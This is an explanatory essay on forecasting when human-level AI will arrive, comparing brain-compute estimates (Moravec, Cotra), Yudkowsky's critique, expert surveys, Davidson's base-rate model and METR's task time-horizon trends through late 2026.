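| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | 2030 |
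| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2008 | 10^14 | A personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Moravec's predicted date moved partly because the target for computing power rose a hundredfold over this period. Much of the rest of the shift came from a change in who was expected to pay for the machine. In 1974 Moravec imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. No government took up the idea, and he based his later predictions on cheaper and cheaper machines, which would take longer to become powerful enough.

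People dispute Moravec's 1988 forecast most. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with several forecasters, has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Other readers of Moravec's book object that the passage about 2010 concerns a supercomputer. The forecast was too cautious about hardware. Several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky puts the arrival of this hardware in 2008, which is several years too late. If the forecast was about human-level AI, it was wrong, because none existed by 2010.

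Moravec pushed back his estimate in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). He now rated a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, still 10,000 times too weak to match the brain, and expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years. He gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellect. By his figures, personal computers had become about 100 times faster since 1997, doubling every 20 months, whereas the 1998 paper had them doubling every year. At that slower pace, the 13 doublings still needed would take until about 2030.

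Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown and found that 2015 prices agreed well with Moravec's earlier graph. Graphics processors may explain the difference, because they were becoming the cheapest source of computing and Moravec had counted ordinary processors.

Grace disagreed with Moravec more seriously about what counts as affordable. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than a person's work is worth. Grace argued that somebody would build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million. This threshold is a thousand times Moravec's, and on the same data and trend it brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

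Kevin Drum's later articles also mix up the dates for the hardware and for AI. In his 2017 sequel for Mother Jones, he expected visible progress towards AI in about 2025, a tenth of a brain's power in about 2035 and full human-level AI in about 2045. In 2013 he had allowed fifteen years between the hardware and the AI, but in the 2017 timetable they arrive together.

The article also contains a much faster timetable. Drum wrote that the price of a brain's worth of computing would probably fall from more than $100 million to less than $1 million in another ten years, which means halving every 18 months. The slower timetable, from a tenth of a brain in 2035 to a whole one in 2045, requires computing power to double only every three years. Drum did not say which machine the slower timetable described, so the article could be read as dating a brain's worth of computing to 2017, 2027 or 2045.

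Drum was clearer in a short 2018 post, again for Mother Jones. He estimated that the price of computing power had fallen sevenfold in four years, and guessed that in about a decade any AI researcher who wanted a machine with a brain's power could afford one. He expected true AI in two or three decades, between about 2038 and 2048, with software as the likely bottleneck. He thought cheap hardware would still help, because tens of thousands of people could then work on the software instead of one or two hundred with gigantic budgets.

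### From running a brain to training a model

Modern AI required forecasters to account for the computation used in training. Developers train a model by running it on a vast number of examples and adjusting it after each batch, rather than writing its abilities by hand. Training takes far more computation than using the finished model once. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. Moravec had anticipated some of this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot.

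If training turns computation into software, a forecaster can quantify part of the software problem. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, attempted this in a 2020 report known as "biological anchors". She used estimates such as Carlsmith's to judge how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain. She then estimated how many examples the network would need, which depends on whether it has to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Multiplying the two gives the number of operations needed for training. Finally, she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend and how much algorithms would improve, to find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

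The target is now a total number of operations instead of a speed. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in thirty years. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, a tenth of that total, yet the model was far below human level. Nobody knew the right total, so Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates. The largest covered all the computation in the brains of all animals over the history of evolution.

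Cotra's report forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks all these calculations share one mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the arrival date depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing power but not the knowledge, and they have almost no information about how knowledge changes the requirement. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the available power meets it, but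 forecasters can learn very little from the brain about where that point is.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration compares computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy in completely different ways. He argues that the same is true of computation.

Yudkowsky's objection is somewhat unfair to Moravec, who based his exchange rate on a comparison of the retina with programs that do a similar job. But Moravec had to assume that the same rate would hold for language and reasoning, where no program of the time came close to a person, and the objection is strong against that assumption.

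Defenders of the method often argue that being wrong about the brain changes the forecast little. In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec says that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by only ten years of Moore's law. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec's number has no useful connection to the true requirement, so there is no reason to center a range on it, however wide.

Cotra's report contains a better defense. By the time developers can afford to reach transformative AI by one known route, somebody will probably have reached it by that route or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives something like a latest plausible date. This works only if the known route leads to transformative AI at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it does, and suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

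The evidence since then is mixed. Yudkowsky was wrong about scaling, since larger models of broadly the same kind kept improving. Astral Codex Ten reports that as of early 2026 no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra assumed. But data on algorithms have supported Yudkowsky's argument that researchers would find more efficient methods much faster than Cotra's model allowed. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that, at that rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program.

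### Hardware forecasts against the machines of 2025 and 2026

Moravec's 1998 forecast for the speed of cheap hardware was accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. Nvidia rates it at about 56 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. By Grace's conversion, Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is about 30 trillion such operations a second. The card needs a computer around it, which adds to the price, but a machine at roughly the right price reached the target in the middle of the decade he predicted.

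Moravec's paper also set a target for memory, which people rarely mention. He estimated that a humanlike machine would need 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of that. In 1998 Moravec could treat speed and memory as one problem because they had grown in step throughout the history of computing, but on cheap AI hardware memory now lags behind speed.

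Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2023. The 2025 card falls short of that by a factor of about 350, or between eight and nine doublings.

Drum's 2017 price forecast is easier to check against the chips used in data centers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI and has typically sold for around $30,000. Matching Drum's estimate for the brain, 10 to 50 petaflops, therefore takes 10 to 50 chips, which cost $300,000 to $1.5 million before the expense of connecting and housing them. He had expected that much computing power to cost less than $1 million by about 2027. In the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, an H100 is about a fifteenth as fast, and the same computing power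 costs millions of dollars.

Drum's original date of 2025 for brain-level hardware was therefore years too late for a government laboratory, roughly right for a company and too early for a household.

The growth of training computation matters more for Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 assessment in which John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because the computation in the largest training runs rose 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

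The two forecasters had come close on spending and on the price of computing. Their big error was on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because a transformative task seemed harder to optimize for than a simple benchmark. Later research indicated that gains were faster on hard tasks, where researchers had not yet found the easy improvements.

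The gap in the model was about twelve orders of magnitude, or forty doublings. Over that distance, the growth rate matters far more than the exact target. Closing the gap takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander notes that removing all of Cotra's brain-based targets except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's report had put the chance of human-level AI by then at less than 10%. The new date is based on much better data about growth, but it still depends on a guess about how much computation is enough. Alexander observes that 2030 also matches current opinion in the field. This is only mild support, since many who hold that opinion have been watching the same trends.

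## Judging how far the field has come from its own history

Some forecasters estimate how much of the distance to machine intelligence AI has already covered, without reference to the brain. Looking at the same systems, they have made forecasts that differ by centuries.

### Weak systems as mileposts

In his companion post for Mother Jones, Drum called driverless cars and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, mileposts and "demonstrations of how close we are". He complained that people always ask for examples of AI and that the available ones seem like "pretty weak tea", but he thought this was a good sign, because in the lake story there is almost nothing to see until shortly before the end. In a passage from his main article, quoted in The Daily Beast, he applied the same idea to the past. Computers went from ballistics to accounting, word processing and speech recognition,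 and none of it felt like progress towards AI, because even a thousandth of a brain's power is not much more than a hamster's.

The argument depends on progress being exponential, the target staying fixed, and computing power being the quantity that matters. Even if all three hold, weak systems do not show that arrival is close. With ten doublings left, a field has reached about a thousandth of its target, and with thirty left, about a billionth. Its systems look weak in both cases, but at 18 months per doubling, the first field is 15 years from its target and the second is 45.

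The rule for updating probabilities makes the problem clear:

odds that AI is near, after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AI is near ÷ probability if AI is far)

Weak systems are almost certain in both cases, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If "near" means within five years, weak systems count slightly against it, because at Drum's pace the field would already have reached a tenth of its target and should have produced visible results.

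Drum's positive reason for thinking AI was close was the estimate that computers had a thousandth of a brain's power, and the mileposts add no further support. A series of systems would be more informative than a single weak one if somebody could say how much closer speech recognition is to human ability than ballistics is.

### Robots matched to animals

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) tried to judge the field's progress by comparing machines with animals. He likened industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates. He expected computing power to grow a thousandfold in the next decade, which should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. According to a SIAM News review of his later book *Robot*, he expected later generations of robots, perhaps ten years apart, to have the spatial perception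 of a lizard, then the adaptability of a mouse, the imagination of a monkey and finally human reasoning.

In 1999 Moravec gave each generation of robots a computing speed: 5,000 MIPS for the lizard, 100,000 for the mouse, 5 million for the monkey and 100 million for the human. Each step multiplies computing power by 20 or 50, which takes between four and six doublings. On this scale, if computing power doubles at a steady rate, the field moves from one generation to the next at a roughly steady pace.

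Moravec also estimated that robots were repeating the evolution of human intelligence about 10 million times as fast as it first happened. Insects appeared more than 400 million years ago, so if robots had reached insect level by the late 1990s, they would need about forty more years to reach human level, which agrees with his date of 2040.

Evolution offers some support for Drum's argument too. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, when more than 98% of the time since the first insects had passed. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, less than two doublings short, yet chimpanzees have no science or writing. An observer would have had little warning of either. However, an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, and elephants have neither, so brain size alone does not guarantee them.

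The comparison with animals has also produced poor forecasts. In 1991 Moravec expected reptile-like machines to become possible within about ten years. In his 1999 Scientific American article, he expected robots with roughly a lizard's abilities by 2010, about nine years later than he had predicted in 1991. He expected them to do chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage.

Moravec said it would count against his argument if robots still lacked a skill after their computers had become powerful enough for it. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gives a possible example. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in power for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could survive outdoors, find their own energy and cooperate to build a home. Machines have also climbed the ladder out of order. Language models wrote fluent prose, which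 no animal below the top step can do, before household robots could reliably tidy a room.

### One record on two scales

Moravec's ladder measures progress in doublings, whereas Drum's critics looked at the amount achieved. The two measures can give very different answers from the same record, both of them correct. In 2010 Drum's lake is 0.13% full, but it has been through 46.6 of the 56.2 doublings it needs, or 83%.

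The amount completed is the right measure of progress if work proceeds at a constant rate. A library that scans the same number of books every day and has scanned 0.1% of them should expect the rest to take 999 times as long. Counting doublings works if each one takes about the same time. Doublings also measure ability if each brings a similar improvement, as in chess, where doubling a program's speed has added a roughly similar number of rating points over a wide range. A claim that AI is 83% of the way there, counted in doublings, needs evidence of steady doubling in the past and a reason to expect it to continue up to the target.

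Another weakness of the higher percentage is that it depends on where the count begins. If Drum had started with a drop of water instead of an ounce, the lake would have needed about nine more doublings at the start. With the same amount of water in 2010, it would have completed 85% of its doublings instead of 83%, but it would have been no closer to full. Drum's figures for real computers run from a trillionth of a brain's power to a thousandth, which is 30 of the 40 doublings needed, or 75%. The number of doublings left is a better guide to a date than percentages of this kind.

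### Asking experts how far their fields have come

Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's forecasts in 1998, tried to measure the field's progress by asking the people who worked in it. *AI Progress Estimate* describes his return in 2012 to a conference on uncertainty in AI, 21 years after he presented his first paper in the field. He was impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event.

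Hanson estimated that in twenty years his part of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, and that progress had not noticeably accelerated. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If 5% takes twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years, leaving 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

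He kept asking experts until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because looking back only at areas that had done well would exaggerate progress. The last column of the table extrapolates from each answer, assuming a constant pace of progress.

| Field | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
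| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
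| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in last five years | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in last five years | 380 |
| Explanations humans can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Two other experts, Boi Faltings and Kautz, told Hanson that programs for constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that obey a set of rules, had reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Rossi worked on much the same kind of problem and put its progress at 10%. They may have been thinking of different tasks or different ideas of human ability. The sample was also small and informal, consisting of people Hanson "happened to ask", as Muehlhauser puts it.

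*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, extrapolated the answers in the same way and got a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. AI Impacts had asked a larger group of machine-learning researchers similar questions in 2016, and their answers implied 36 years from 2020, about a tenth as long.

Experience explains part of the gap. Estimates from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, those from researchers with at least ten implied 86, and those from researchers with at least twenty implied 142. The last group had as much experience as Hanson's sample but included only eight people. If progress had recently sped up, newcomers would have seen mostly the fast part, while veterans would have averaged it with slower decades. This fits with the 67% of 2016 respondents who reported that progress had accelerated.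 Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

We cannot tell from the answers which scale the experts had in mind. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that they may switch scales between questions. An expert might give progress so far as a share of the whole task, expect that share to grow exponentially, and still report no acceleration because the growth rate is steady. An answer of 5% would then leave 4.3 doublings to reach human level. If the share doubles every five years, that takes about 22 years instead of 380.

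Language is the easiest field to check. At Cardie's pace it would have reached human level in 2093, and at Kautz's in 2196. Within about ten years of Cardie's answer, language models were translating, summarizing and answering questions on almost any subject. They still made mistakes, but the field could not have got that far from 20% by gaining one percentage point a year.

Centuries of steady progress also imply an enormous amount of computation. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates that the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or tenfold about every six years. Another 372 years at that pace would lower it by 64 orders of magnitude. Even the largest of Cotra's training estimates, the one based on evolution, is only about 18 orders of magnitude above the computation used for GPT-3. Physical limits would stop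 the price from falling long before then, but extending the experts' pace assumes that the conditions behind it continue. Hanson's conclusion is more plausible if AI mainly lacks ideas, because then extra computation might help very little.

People find it hard to judge how far away an idea is, even in their own subject. MIRI recalls that in the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert expected everyone in his audience to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some of them to see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none to see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. The proof he thought most distant came first, within a few years. Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when MIRI told the story in 2013.

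### Forecasting from the age of the field

Davidson tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) without judging how close the field is to it. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The forecast imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field, and who hears every year how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

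The simplest approach is to treat every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, which he applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If nothing is known in advance and all n trials so far have failed, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

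Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Nobody should have given the Dartmouth workshop even odds of producing AGI within a year. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years becomes 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability based on how long comparable projects have taken. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he adjusted this to a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year, which gives a higher base rate. Technologies that transform work and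 society have been much rarer, so Davidson argued for a value below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The chance then falls with every failure:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, n is the number of failures, and v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson usually takes v as 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and seventy years without success, the chance of success next year is then 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. With v at 0.5, for a forecaster who holds the estimate less firmly, it is 1/440.

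When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m ÷ (N + n + m − 1). In 2020, after 64 failures and with N at 300, the chance of a success over the next 16 years was 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%.

| First-trial probability | Next year's chance after 70 failures | Chance by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 4.2% |
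| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1.5% |

Seventy years of failure should sharply lower the estimate of someone who expected success at once, but hardly change that of someone who started out pessimistic. They lower next year's estimated chance of success by only about a fifth if the initial estimate was 1/300, and by about a fifteenth if it was 1/1,000. Davidson concludes that a long record of failure is a poor argument for a very low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance at 1% must have another reason, such as believing from the start that the task would take many centuries.

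The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000, about when a brain's worth of computing became affordable, raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as 139 trials and the chance was 3.1%. Counting every year as a full trial cuts the chance to 0.22%, but this treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a modern one.

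A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, keeping the chance of success within a century the same. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the two versions were within a factor of two of each other. By then all but one of the steps might be complete, and the person in isolation could not tell whether they were.

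### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, so that the faster the field grows, the more trials a year contains. He assumed that AI research grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in an ordinary field.

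The number of failures also rises, from 64 to about 159, and the 16 years up to 2036 become about 40 trials. By the same formula, the chance is 40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, about twice the result from calendar years. The added failures lower the chance by less than the added future trials raise it, because the initial 300 does not grow.

Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. To compare computation with research, he used a study of image recognition in which better algorithms had cut the computation needed 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed had therefore halved about five and a half times while total research on AI had roughly doubled once. He then assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He calculated a 7% chance of AGI by that year if developers also raised their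 spending on the largest run from about $5 million to $100 million, and a 13% chance if they raised it to $100 billion.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computation is higher than the figure for either spending scenario because Davidson also gave half the weight to a late start date, which leaves out most of the earlier failures. He then combined the three definitions and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his longer-term results as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, whereas Cotra had estimated 50% by 2052.

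Computation has since grown much faster than in Davidson's lower scenario, in which the largest training run grows about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. At the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, that growth takes only six years. On this definition, most of the trials he cautiously spread over sixteen years have already happened.

### What the age of the field adds to direct measurements

Davidson said his method is of little use when people can measure the fraction of progress made and how fast it is rising, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. The method deliberately excludes evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term predictions too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

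Forecasters now have direct measurements, such as the length of tasks that AI models can complete, so they have little reason to rely on the field's age alone, though they can still start from it. A starting probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. To raise it to an even chance, the measurements would have to be about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Weak systems could never meet that standard, since people would see them in either case. A steep and steady rise in measured ability might meet it, if the tasks represent the whole range of mental work. For abilities that nobody can yet measure, forecasters still have little besides base rates.

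## Projecting from measured capability: the length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, is the best-known direct measurement of what AI systems can do. Forecasters can project it in the same way as computing power. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgment and disputes it.

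### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a financial program by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest takes around 30 hours.

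METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of these tasks and timed them, using more than 800 attempts that came to 2,529 hours. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

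chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could do with 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those they could do with 50% reliability, which corresponds to an s of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50-minute horizon would complete 80% of ten-minute tasks, 20% of tasks that take just over four hours and about one in eight tasks that take a working day.

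The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. Even where a model's overall success rate is 50%, its results vary widely between tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third.

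### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In the March 2025 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

The tasks soon became too easy to measure the newest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at five hours and 20 minutes. The horizon had still doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

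Part of that faster pace came from changing the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but the revision shows that the measured pace depends on which tasks are included.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its November 20 update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in a little over 20 months, or about one every four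 months. That is slightly slower than the reported pace, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

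This is probably because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a program can check the answer in seconds. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to confirm. Epoch AI found the same pattern in other data, with the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that judgment has improved too, but there is no comparable trend from which to project a date for it.

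### Projecting to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks requires log₂(2,000 ÷ 27), or 6.2, doublings. That would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 43 months at the older pace of seven. The table counts from November 20, 2026.

| Target | Hours | Remaining doublings | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
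|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 167 | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year | 2,000 | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | 6,000 | 7.8 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.5 | May 2030 | August 2033 |

Even at the old pace, AI would now reach the one-month horizon before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues projected. At the recent pace, it would go from tasks that take a year to tasks that take a 40-year career in only 19 months.

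The calculation assumes, among other things, that the doubling time stays constant. AI may already be speeding up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time, and a shortage of money or chips could lengthen it.

The projection also assumes that longer tasks, up to 2,000 hours, resemble the ones METR has tried. METR counts something as a long task only if it is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Many people spend the year on hundreds of small jobs, and a model with a horizon of a day or two might be able to do that work. But a single project that takes one person a year, such as designing a large piece of software, may require kinds of planning that no 27-hour task tests.

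Finally, the projection is for a 50% chance of success. At the ratio in the 2025 paper, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 400 hours. An employer who needs 80% reliability on year-long projects would have to wait another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace.

### What horizon would count as human-level

METR's data don't show that AI reaches human level at a working year or any other task length. METR has given three reasons why even a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, while an employee who knows the project does the same work much faster. The tasks are mostly about software. They also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The best models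 have since passed eight hours, and all three reasons still apply.

Forecasters have had to use their own judgment to set the required horizon. In the AI Futures Project's updates of April and August 2026, one author cut it from three years to one. By the arithmetic above, that change brings the date forward by only just under six months at the recent pace, or 11 months at the old one.

But a finite target may be the wrong idea, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. Suppose skilled professionals complete 30% of a set of month-long tasks and a model completes 40%. The model does better than the professionals, but its 50% horizon is still shorter than a month.

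*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, compares models with people instead of with a fixed success rate. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which people overtake the model. If a model's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, there may be no such length, and the horizon is then infinite. Models just short of that point have extremely long horizons, such as the 444 billion minutes in the title, or about 845,000 years. The figure is not meant literally. The post argues that horizons at a fixed reliability are a poor marker of human-level ability and probably understate progress. It estimated that models would catch up with people on METR's tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 against a stronger group of people.

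That estimate has held up rather well on coding and optimization, where models now usually match the people METR tested. But the same models could not design one useful evaluation. AI can therefore meet a target defined by software tasks and still lack much of what people mean by human-level AI.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If some necessary skill has a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's, it is ten doublings behind. At software's recent pace of growth, it would reach any given target three years after software does. The delay would be longer if its horizon grew more slowly, which may well happen with skills that are hard to check. The date for human-level AI would then depend on that skill rather than the one METR can measure best.

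### How reliable the measurements are

The data is weakest for the longest tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12 hours. The November update has more long tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each would be very expensive.

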